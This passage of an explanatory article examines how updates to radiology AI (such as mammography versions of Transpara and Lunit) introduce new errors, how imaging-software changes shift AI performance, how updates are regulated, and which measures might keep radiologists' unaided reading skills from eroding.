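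Excluding the affected cases has limits too. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried identifying those patients to the new model, but neither approach fully restored performance. In the 2020 intensive-care simulations, the most effective remedy was to discard every new case the model had classified as positive. To address missed cancers, a screening programme would instead have to discard every image the model left unmarked. That would remove most of the healthy women, along with the 30 cancers that radiologists had found without the model's help, which are the most valuable cases for improving the model.

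Adam and colleagues also suggest detecting the problem by comparing the share of positive cases that the model identifies before and after doctors start using it. In the cancer example, this share would rise from 93.8% to 96.8%. But it would take well over 100,000 mammograms to collect 1,000 cancers, and the share of reported cancers that the AI had marked would also rise if it helped radiologists find more of the cancers it marks, even if they missed no more of the others. To tell the difference, the programme would still need to follow up the women whose mammograms both the model and the radiologist had classified as normal.

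## What happens to a radiologist's knowledge of the model when a new version arrives?

After a year of reading with the same model version, a radiologist knows some of its strengths and weaknesses. She may have learned that it often marks skin folds and almost never misses microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Then the manufacturer releases a more accurate version. It marks fewer skin folds but misses some specks that the old version would have marked. The screen looks the same. If she keeps relying on the AI to find the specks, she will miss cancers she would have found with the old version's help.

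### When a better model makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes a score, called backward compatibility, for how well an update preserves what users have learned. It is the number of cases that both versions get right, divided by the number that the old version got right. A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors.

Suppose version 1 gets 90 of every 100 cases right, version 2 gets 94 right, and their compatibility is 0.95. Both versions are then right in 85.5 cases (0.95 × 90), so version 2 gets 4.5 cases wrong that version 1 got right. These make up three-quarters of version 2's 6 errors, and they are cases where readers had learned to trust the AI. The numbers for 1,000 cases are as follows:

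| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Version 1 wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, version 1 gets 900 right, and a radiologist knows exactly where it fails. She accepts its answer in those 900 cases and reads the other 100 herself, getting 80 right, so together they make 20 errors. Version 2 makes only 60 errors, but 45 of them are in cases that version 1 got right. If she keeps working the same way, she accepts those 45 errors and still makes 20 of her own, for a total of 65. A colleague who accepts every answer goes from 100 errors to 60. The update has more than tripled her errors, and she now does slightly worse than he does. If she learns where version 2 fails and reads those 60 cases as accurately as before, she can get down to 12 errors.

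The real loss would be smaller, because nobody knows a model that well and a radiologist also looks at the images on which she trusts the AI. But a hospital can't know what to expect from accuracy figures alone. With the same two accuracies, compatibility could be anywhere from 0.93, if all 60 of version 2's errors were new, to 1, if none were.

A single compatibility score for all cases would also be misleading in screening, where almost everyone is healthy. In the earlier example of a year's 5,000 mammograms, the AI was right about 27 cancers and 4,572 healthy women. If a new version missed 9 of those cancers and changed nothing else, its compatibility would still be 0.998. Screening needs separate scores for women with and without cancer.

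### What happened when the AI changed during the game

The researchers tested updates in the assembly-line game, in which online workers learned when to trust an AI called Marvin. The game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, Marvin still made errors on the same kind of object after the update. For others, the errors narrowed to a subset of those objects, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. For the rest, Marvin began making errors on objects it used to get right.

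Workers did better after the update that narrowed the boundary. Those whose Marvin made new errors did worse than workers who got no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Their performance stabilized again as they learned the new boundary.

The workers saw the result of every choice immediately. A screening radiologist would relearn some things almost as fast. At about 400 false marks a year, she would see 100 from the new version within three months and would soon notice if it had stopped marking skin folds. New misses would be much rarer than false marks. If the new version missed 5% of the 27 cancers a year that the old one marked, that would be one or two cancers a year, and she might never hear about some of them. She would soon stop being overcautious about marks, but she could keep trusting unmarked images too much until the next update.

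### Can developers avoid new errors?

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors on cases the old version got right, because the usual training objective doesn't depend on the old version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports simulated updates for three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The researchers trained a first model on 200 records and a second on 5,000. The second always ranked cases better, but its compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct predictions that it also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76.

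These scores probably exaggerate the problem for commercial products, whose first versions learn from far more than 200 records. The lowest score, for hospital deaths, also can't be due to learning alone. A model that gets wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor got right can match the predecessor's accuracy only if the predecessor was right at most 62.5% of the time. If the predecessor was right more often than that, the new model made more errors overall despite ranking patients better, which would suggest a badly placed threshold.

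The proposed remedy adds a second penalty during training:

*L*_c = *L* + λ_c · *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for wrong or unsure answers. *D* is the same penalty, counted only for cases that the old version got right, and λ_c sets its weight. Training therefore penalizes new errors more than errors the old version also made. In the simulations, developers could make updates much more compatible this way before accuracy fell noticeably, but full compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot.

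*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) adapts the idea to models that rank patients by risk, as a triage model does. The original score depends on each version's threshold, so two models that rank patients perfectly can look incompatible. The rank-based score uses pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. Of the pairs the old model ordered correctly, it measures the share that the new model also orders correctly. In an example with 30 such pairs, the old model ordered 26 correctly and the new one kept 25 of them, for a score of 25/26.

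When Ötles and colleagues rewarded this kind of compatibility during training, the score rose by 0.019 on intensive-care data (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), with no significant loss in ranking accuracy. They did not test clinicians, so it is unclear whether a doctor would notice such a small gain.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) goes further and fits each update to the individual user's experience with the old version. This makes sense for a person working alone, but in a radiology department two readers could see different marks on the same mammogram, which would make double reading and teaching harder.

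For all these methods, developers also need to know which cases the old version got right. If they judge this from reports that radiologists wrote with the old version's help, they will count some of its errors as correct. The extra penalty would then make the new version more likely to repeat the errors that radiologists had failed to correct. No study appears to have tested this, but it follows from how the penalty works.

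### Two versions of a mammography product

Compatibility can rarely be calculated for a real product, but breast screening makes it possible. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 examinations performed in Norway between 2009 and 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and the Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7. Radiologists had read the Norwegian examinations without AI, and the researchers knew which women had cancer at screening or within two years of it.

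Counting the top score of 10 as a correct answer for a woman with cancer gives these results:

| | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 737 | 200 | 937 |
| Top score from version 1.7 | 642 | 90 | 732 |
| Top score from version 2.1 | 689 | 89 | 778 |
| Top score from both versions | 631 | 66 | 697 |
| Compatibility | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The new version is better overall. It gave the top score to 83% of the cancers, compared with 78% for the old one. But 35 of the 159 cancers that didn't get the top score from the new version had received it from the old one.

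Two versions of a model can perform similarly on average yet flag different cancers. The old version gave the top score to 90 interval cancers and the new one to 89, but the new version dropped 24 of the original 90 and added 23 others. Both radiologists had called the mammogram normal for 20 of the 24 dropped cancers, so the old version could have added something to what they saw. However, a lower score could still be a 9, which counts as intermediate risk. Some of these cancers may also have been invisible at the time, and the old version could have given the mammogram a top score because of an unrelated feature.

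The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 25.2% for the old version. So it agreed with radiologists more often both when they were right and when they raised a false alarm, but it found no more of the cancers they had missed. One possible explanation is that training made its judgments more like those of radiologists. The study can't confirm this, and the researchers suggest instead that there may be a limit to how many interval cancers any AI can detect. If they are right, later versions will improve mainly on cancers that radiologists already find.

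The UK's Royal College of Radiologists describes a less reassuring update in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). A hospital audited a tool that measures lung nodules by running two versions on the same CT scans. The versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their measurements of a nodule's size differed enough to change the follow-up. The college doesn't say how many scans the audit covered or which version was more accurate, so the new one may have been better. But a radiologist who had learned how far to trust the old version's measurements would have had to learn this again for the new one.

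Some comparisons find almost no change. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study of two versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 test cases. The old version had an area under the curve of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the new one had 0.94 and 88.2%. Neither sensitivity nor the area under the curve differed significantly. This is good evidence that the update did no great harm on average, but the two versions could still have missed different cancers, as the Transpara versions did.

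### When the mammography machine changes instead

The boundary can also move without an update to the AI. In north-east Scotland, researchers ran a commercial model called Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening programme had recalled.

The manufacturer then calculated a threshold for the local machines, which worked better until the screening service upgraded the machines' software. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The AI version stayed the same throughout, and the human first readers' recall rate stayed in roughly the same range. Using separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade reduced the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%, still more than twice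 the first readers' 5.4%.

After the upgrade, the AI's recall rate tripled with the local threshold and was nearly 50% with the standard one. The Royal College of Radiologists merges these results when it describes this as a site where the rate tripled to nearly 50%. The AI was running on old examinations, so no radiologist had to deal with the extra alerts.

A radiologist would notice if alerts tripled overnight, but she could easily miss a smaller shift, and she couldn't predict its direction. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models that classify breast lesions from an ultrasound measurement of stiffness, using data from before and after an update to the imaging software. The area under the curve rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third.

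Such differences are probably common between hospitals too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions and settings, but did not measure their effect on AI. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial model on three kinds of machine in Switzerland and found that its performance varied considerably (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). The study had only 130 cancers across the three, so its estimates of sensitivity for each can't be precise. Still, a radiologist who reads for several sites may face several error boundaries under a single software version number.

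She also needs to know whether the AI has read the image. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a later study in the same part of Scotland, found that an old coding error had kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. Her knowledge of the model won't help if she mistakes a missing result for a clear one.

### How updates reach the reader

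In the United States, a manufacturer can apply for a new clearance when it changes a model. *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit* (Hall, 2026) reports one such clearance in April. Version 1.2 can compare a mammogram with up to two earlier ones, and it offers a choice of thresholds. Both features affect what readers should expect from the model. Radiologists in the Danish screening programme could overrule their AI on 14 cancers partly because they could see earlier images, which the AI could not use. Readers who had learned to compensate for this limitation would have to reconsider that habit with a model that uses earlier images. A hospital that can choose the threshold can also change which errors the model makes without installing a new version.

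The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes another route, in which a manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the product. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

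European rules are moving in the same direction. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) reports that manufacturers who want to update a model without re-approval in the EU or the United States need to monitor its quality in real use and describe how they will collect data and retrain it. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, manufacturers mainly have to comply with existing EU medical device law.

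Faster updates should bring improvements to patients sooner, and monitoring should catch a version that performs badly, but neither adds much to a radiologist's knowledge of the model. A validation test that checks only whether average accuracy has held up would pass version 2 in the example above, despite its 45 new errors.

Since October 2024, UK regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-ray images, including the current version and the year they installed it. This lets a hospital work out which version a radiologist was using when she made a decision. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests questions for suppliers, including how they communicate updates and whether they recheck performance afterwards, but none about which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. Hospitals could add that question, and a manufacturer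 could answer it by running both versions on the same test set. A few example images of the new errors would probably help radiologists more than a compatibility score.

### Three readers and three versions

No published study appears to have followed radiologists through several versions of a model, so claims about how a new version affects different generations of radiologists rest on argument. Suppose three hypothetical colleagues work in a department that is about to install version 3. Ruth learned to read scans before the department had any AI. Tom trained with version 1, and Mei, a resident, has only read scans with version 2.

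Ruth has had to learn where two versions fail, and some of what she remembers about version 1 may now mislead her. But when version 3 leaves a suspicious area unmarked, she can judge the area herself without knowing anything about the software. How well she can still do this depends on how much unaided reading she has done since the AI arrived, and the evidence on that comes mostly from colonoscopy.

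Tom's knowledge of radiology and his knowledge of version 1 are harder to separate. Suppose he learned from version 1 to report nipple shadows as nodules, and version 2 no longer marks them. Tom may overrule version 2 and report the shadows anyway, or he may drop the habit because the marks are gone. In the experiments with invented tissue samples, people who had used a biased AI kept making some of its errors after it was switched off. Those experiments did not test the effect of replacing the biased AI with a better one.

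Mei has never seen the AI change. If version 3's output differs from what she expects, she has to decide whether it corrects an error in version 2 or is a new error. She may have learned version 2's error as a fact about disease. If she accepted all of version 3's output, she would avoid some of version 2's mistakes but accept all the new ones.

This account is pessimistic, because residents also learn from supervisors, pathology results and textbooks, none of which change with the software. Mei would be worst off if Ruth had retired and Tom were her supervisor. A resident might even benefit from an update, because when two versions disagree about the same image, it shows that neither can be assumed correct. A department could use such cases for teaching, much as Fu and colleagues used an AI's inconsistent answers about thyroid nodules.

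### Who could judge version 3?

If few people in the department read well unaided, the department needs another way to find out whether version 3 is an improvement. For cancer screening, pathology and follow-up can provide most of the evidence. As the Norwegian comparison shows, a programme can run the new version on past examinations with known outcomes and compare it with the previous version before any radiologist sees it, without anyone having to read the mammograms again.

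Longer follow-up makes the test harder and its results more realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's model on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first readers' was 43.7%. These figures look low because they count cancers that appeared long after the examination.

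But old examinations come from old machines. When the model from the Google study ran on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. Outcomes for current images take years to arrive, and by then the manufacturer may have released another version.

Curated test sets are quicker. The study of Lunit's two versions used PERFORMS, a British scheme in which screening readers test themselves every year on difficult cases with confirmed outcomes. Someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer. If the AI marks the wrong spot in a breast that contains cancer, scoring that ignores location may count the cancer as found. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) therefore also checked the location of marks on 1,200 mammograms. Pathology can confirm that a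 woman had cancer, but a reader usually has to show where it was on the image.

Classifying interval cancers also takes skilled readers. In the first Scottish study, radiologists looked back at earlier mammograms to decide whether each interval cancer had been visible. The AI would have recalled all three women whose cancers were clearly visible, and also 15 of the 56 in whom the radiologists could see nothing. If the radiologists making these judgements have learned to read mammograms as the AI does, they may call a cancer invisible because the AI missed it, and the AI would then seem to have made fewer avoidable errors than it did.

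The case for skilled readers is stronger outside cancer screening, where there may be no pathology result to check the software against. Most small lung nodules, for example, are never examined by a pathologist. For the 20% of patients whose follow-up might have changed with the nodule software, a radiologist who measures the nodules without it may be the best available judge of whether that change would be right.

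Routine monitoring also depends on radiologists reading scans independently of the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking how often the two disagree, and gives a rise from 3% to 8% for collapsed lungs as an example of a reason to investigate. But if version 3 starts missing some collapsed lungs and the radiologists miss them too, the disagreement rate will stay at 3%. In Scotland, the AI's alerts increased while the human readers' recall rate stayed steady, which helped to show that the extra alerts did not come from a change in the women being screened. If the readers had relied on the AI's results, they might have started recalling more women too.

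The same problem could eventually affect comparisons between AI and people. The human results in the Lunit study came from more than 1,200 readers who took the tests between 2012 and 2023, and most of them presumably learned to read images without AI. If later readers do worse unaided, version 3 could outperform them by a wider margin than version 2 outperformed earlier readers, even if version 3 is no more accurate than version 2.

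## Which skills need keeping, and what keeps them?

Wu points out that when CT and MRI arrived, radiologists concentrated on reading cross-sections of the body, and some of the skills for interpreting conventional X-rays became less important. Wu also sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive or computational work out of habit if AI can do it reliably.

Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a similar example from surgery. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications.

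Practising a skill that software does better also has a drawback, because radiologists may miss more cancers. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year read 500 of them without AI to stay in practice, at those rates she would find about two fewer cancers every three years. This estimate is rough because two radiologists read each mammogram in the trial's comparison group.

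In the Norwegian screening data discussed earlier, radiologists detected 69 cancers that the AI gave low scores and missed 122 that it gave top scores. If they lost all ability to find those 69, the AI would have to lead them to 69 of the 122 missed cancers, or 57%, for the programme to find as many as before. Someone would still have to decide which women with high scores to recall.

People who want to keep unaided reading reply that radiologists need it to supervise the AI, that software sometimes fails, and that a hospital's patients may differ from those in the training data.

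### Does supervising an AI take the skill of reading?

Wu argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Langlotz adds, in El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*, that an AI can be more reliable than an expert on average and still make some errors that people would not. A skilled radiologist could catch those errors even if the AI usually outperforms her.

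The experiments partly support this. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms better than inexperienced ones did. But the readers in Taib's study were also experienced, and with the AI on they missed many cancers that they had found without it. They had the skill but did not use it, so keeping radiologists skilled is not enough to make them good supervisors.

The argument also assumes that a radiologist will go on checking each result. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an alternative in which AI and radiologists do different parts of the work. If software handled a group of routine cases alone, nobody would need to read those cases to supervise it. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, says that AI is not ready yet, and that the discussion will change when systems can competently handle the range of work a senior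 resident does. But Seth's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York's public hospital system, as saying "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth, who works for an AI company that sells to radiologists, disagrees because radiologists do more than analyse images.

Separate roles would still require some skilled readers. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies, with clinical experts among their members, certify such systems. These bodies may need people who can read images without AI, but a few experts could do that work, so certification would not require every radiologist to keep up the skill.

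### When the software is off or the patients are different

Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the same conference as Chehade that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. Outages matter more in urgent work, such as diagnosing a suspected stroke, than in screening, which can usually wait a day for the software to come back. Failures can also go unnoticed, like the coding error in Scotland that kept some women's images from reaching the AI.

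A radiologist may also move to a hospital that has no AI. Wu thinks radiologists should be able to practise safely with or without it, because access will be unequal. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) compares this with how airline pilots still practise manual landings although they rely heavily on automation. The comparison shows why radiologists would practise without AI, but not how much practice they would need.

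Chehade's example fits radiology poorly here. Surgeons usually learn of a complication during or soon after the operation, so they could see whether the new technology was working well. But when a radiologist and an AI both miss a cancer, the error may go unnoticed for years.

Pesapane warns that a model can give different results in a different population and can deteriorate without any obvious sign. The clearest examples of changed performance so far involve machines rather than populations. The Scottish upgrade, for instance, tripled the AI's recall rate. Radiologists also learn from a limited range of patients, so someone who moves to another country may misjudge diseases that are common there. Unlike a model, they can ask about a patient's history or seek a colleague's opinion when an image looks unfamiliar.

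A skill can become inadequate even if doctors keep it. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that doctors learn to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories, while medicine increasingly regroups patients by molecular features or predicted risk. A test of whether doctors can still do an old task unaided would not show whether they understand the new groups. This is a reason not to treat radiologists' skills in a particular year as the standard to preserve.

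The case for keeping a skill is strongest when the software's errors take a long time to appear or when the patient can't wait. The table applies these two criteria to four tasks.

| Task | How a software error would come to light | If nobody could do it unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a lung nodule | Someone measures it again on the stored scan | Most measurements could wait |
| Dismissing a false mark | Further tests find nothing, usually within weeks | More healthy people would have tests |
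| Finding a cancer with no mark | Symptoms or a later scan, perhaps years afterwards | Nobody would find it until then |
| Reading an emergency scan | The patient may get worse within hours | Treatment could be delayed during an outage |

A department could let most of its radiologists stop measuring nodules by hand, as long as a few could still check the software. Searching an unmarked image is a harder skill to give up, and radiologists have the least chance to test it at work because the AI misses so few cancers.

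### Three views of the radiologist in 2035

Which skills radiologists need also depends on what their job becomes. For *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten each used a common template to write a job description for 2035 without consulting the others, then compared their answers on seven points. Korchi and Agten are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment and software.

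| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand for imaging | Falls, because each does more | Falls, and the profession splits into tiers |
| Routine images | AI makes the initial detection, and the radiologist keeps full authority | AI drafts a report and the radiologist validates it | AI works alone and people audit it |
| Effect on skill | Fluency with AI makes up for lost practice | A concern, left unresolved | Auditors do different work from reading a new image |

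Korchi, Beger and Agten all expect AI to do more of the routine reading while a radiologist remains accountable. Korchi thinks AI will create enough new uses for imaging to outweigh the time it saves. Beger thinks there will be fewer radiologists, with a harder and better job of reading ambiguous, rare or urgent cases. Agten foresees a small group of highly paid subspecialists, a second group who do procedures such as guiding needles, and a large remote workforce that audits AI results for little more than a resident's pay.

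The three authors cite two trials that fit Beger's view best. In the Swedish trial and a British one that replaced the second reader with AI, people did 44% and 46% less reading, with equivalent performance. Those reductions don't determine how many radiologists hospitals will employ, because hospitals can use the time to examine more patients. Readers who commented online made this objection, noting that digital image archives and voice recognition had led to more work, not more free time. The authors acknowledge that Agten's view has the least direct evidence, since no one yet uses AI to report alone on that scale.

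None of the three futures solves the problem of how radiologists would gain and keep their skills. Little evidence supports Korchi's assumption that fluency with AI can replace practice. Medical students at West China Hospital who had trained with an AI were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. In Beger's future, radiologists would see mostly difficult cases and lose most of their practice on normal ones. In Agten's, the auditors would have to catch the AI's errors but would get little practice at reading without it. Residents might also no longer read enough routine images to become the subspecialists who would be needed.

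Beger and colleagues advise new radiologists to build abilities that would be useful in every version: a subspecialty, procedures, fluency with AI and good relationships with other doctors and patients. They don't list reading routine images unaided, although any radiologist who validates the AI's routine reports would depend on that skill.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

According to VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, no clinical trial has yet proved that any strategy prevents deskilling. The evidence for the main proposals is uneven, and some of it concerns reading with the AI on rather than skill without it.

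| Measure | Unaided skill | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before seeing the AI's output | No lasting gain among eight residents who probably read this way | More cancers found when the AI checked two readers' results |
| Sessions without AI | Mixed results from colonoscopy, none from a trial of such sessions | Not the aim |
| Warning people about AI errors | Fewer copied errors among lay people, on a test straight afterwards | Mixed results |
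| Feedback on how people use AI | Better than AI without feedback in an arithmetic experiment, but no clear gain over practice without AI | Fewer requests for complete answers |
| Test sets, planted errors, logs and failure conferences | Proposals that rest here on reasoning | Proposals that rest here on reasoning |

No measure in the table has been shown to preserve radiologists' unaided skill.

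### Reading before seeing the AI's output

In one approach, the software hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, and she then compares the two. Wu recommends this for trainees, so that they learn to compare their reasoning with the AI's instead of following it. Pesapane recommends it for radiologists generally and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on the AI's answer.

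Requiring radiologists to answer before they see the AI's marks adds a little time. If looking at the image again took 30 seconds, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would spend about 42 extra hours. On busy days, she might also give a token answer just to make the marks appear. The software could make this harder by requiring her to mark any suspicious area and decide whether to recall the patient. It would also have to hide triage flags until then.

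The main advantage is that the patient still gets the AI's help while the radiologist practises searching the whole image. But she may search less carefully if she knows the AI will check her work, and the AI's answers on earlier cases can still influence her. VietNamNet mentions a related measure, requiring doctors to justify accepting an AI's suggestion. This could make them think about a false mark, but would do little when the AI misses a cancer, because there is no suggestion to accept.

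### Sessions without AI and test sets

A department could also switch the AI off for some sessions. The colonoscopy studies are a rough guide to whether this would work. Endoscopists in Poland and Japan kept doing some procedures without AI, but their unaided detection fell only in Poland. So regular unaided work may help, but it doesn't guarantee that skill or attention will last.

To protect patients, the hospital could run the AI after each session and have someone review any case where it disagrees with the radiologist before the reports go out. This would catch most of the cancers that the radiologist missed and the AI found, but it would require some extra reading.

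Unaided screening sessions would give a radiologist little practice at finding cancer. At a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 500 mammograms would include about three. Test sets, such as those in Britain's PERFORMS scheme, include many more cancers. They put no patient at risk, and readers can see the correct answers soon afterwards, which ordinary screening rarely allows.

A test set can also measure deskilling if radiologists repeat it over the years with the AI off, but it is better for checking a department than for judging an individual, whose score would be imprecise. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of the cancers in a test (24 of 30). Her score on another set of 30 would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. For ten radiologists together, a change of about 6 points would be enough, if the two sets were equally hard.

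### Planted errors, logs and failure conferences

In the earlier example of a year's screening, the AI missed only 3 cancers among 5,000 women. A department could add more such cases by slipping in old mammograms that show a cancer, with the AI's mark removed. Adding one a month would raise the number from 3 to 15 a year. The software would tell the radiologist straight away whether she had found the cancer, which is feedback she rarely gets on real misses.

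The hospital would have to keep planted cases out of real patients' records and tell radiologists that the system uses them. Feedback is probably essential, since frequent errors alone did not stop Taib's readers from relying on the AI. Planted errors could also make radiologists distrust the AI too much. People who see an algorithm make mistakes may start ignoring it even when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and radiologists who did so would miss some of the cancers it finds.

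Pesapane proposes that radiologists write one line in a log each time they overrule the model or it overrules them. After a year, the log would show where the model fails on their own patients. At the false alarm rate in the screening example, a radiologist would dismiss up to 398 of the AI's marks a year, so the log would be long, but each entry would take only a moment. The log would omit errors that the radiologist and the AI share, unless someone added cancers that appeared later. Someone would also have to analyse it, and Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor their AI continuously.

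A log preserves knowledge of the model more than the skill of reading images. It would be more useful if the department used it for teaching. Wu wants trainees to encounter the AI's failures and discuss them, and Pesapane wants radiologists to practise disagreeing with the AI aloud in meetings with other specialists. A monthly conference could do both. If ten radiologists each came across 3 cancers a year that the AI had missed, they would have 30 to discuss, enough to notice a pattern none of them could see alone, such as many of the cancers being close to the chest wall.

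The conference would also provide some unaided practice if the presenter showed each image without marks and asked everyone to commit to an answer. An hour a month for ten radiologists would take a combined 120 hours a year. The conference should include cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, or it would mislead radiologists about which to trust.

### Telling people how they use the AI

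Software could also show users how much of the work they are handing over. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in the UK who practised arithmetic with fractions. Most had a chatbot that gave hints by default and the complete answer only if they asked. They did ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each, then took a six-question test without AI.

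After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which is feedback on their own thinking and learning. It described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice next time. Others earned points for working independently. A correct answer earned 10 points without AI or with only hints, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the complete answer. One group received both the feedback and the points, and another practised without AI.

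| Group | Correct in practice | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that participants asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It also raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant on the planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. The interval for the unaided test just includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect. The points made no significant difference to either outcome.

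The feedback did not clearly beat practice without AI. The group with feedback alone scored 2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, but the averages and standard deviations are compatible with a true difference from about 5 points lower to 9 points higher. The two groups that received feedback averaged between 65% and 66%, almost the same as people who had no AI. Maier and colleagues also describe the result as close to that of the group without AI.

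The experiment is also weak evidence that feedback prevents deskilling. People who used the AI without feedback did not do significantly worse than those who never had the AI, so there was no clear harm to prevent. Part of the benefit in the main analysis came from comparing feedback with all the AI groups that lacked it, including the group with points, which did worst. The test also came straight after practice, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

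Radiology software often shows its marks automatically, so there is no request to discourage. The method would suit a system that shows its output on request, as the one in Brescia did for some of the images. After a session, the system could show a resident, for example, that she had opened the AI's result before recording her own view in 14 of 20 cases. That might change her habits, but a change in habits wouldn't establish that she would read better a year later.

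### What professional bodies and hospitals recommend

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on working with AI, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). The society selected 25 task force members, three engineering advisers and 65 voting members, who voted anonymously on draft statements in February 2025. A statement passed if at least 80% of voters agreed, and all six passed in the first round.

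| Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Users should already be competent in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| They should understand basic AI concepts | 90% |
| Educational programmes should include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Endoscopists should know about automation bias, algorithm aversion and other biases | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
| Hospitals should monitor quality before, during and after introducing AI | 92% |

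These percentages show how many experts agreed, not how well the measures work. The task force found no prospective studies that would let it grade the evidence, so it based the statements on expert opinion. Mori and colleagues say there is no established way to eliminate the biases, and they make no recommendation about when trainees should start using AI. Several of them, including Mori, have received fees or equipment from companies that make endoscopy products.

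The last statement is the most useful for preserving skill, because hospitals that follow it would look for a decline. But a detection rate measured with the AI on could stay high even if endoscopists became worse at working without it. Mori and colleagues suggest that hospitals might need a "washout period" without AI to see how the AI affects people's ability, and could consider withdrawing it if they found harm.

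Pesapane's radiology curriculum has nine items. He wants residents to read images before seeing the AI's result, log their disagreements with it, question where its training data came from, and understand that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. He also wants them to notice when they are reading faster, although he says that people can't notice their own automation bias. Software that records reading times could detect faster reading more reliably. As he points out, none of the nine items is about finding cancer. His curriculum would teach residents to supervise an AI, but they would still need to learn to read images elsewhere.

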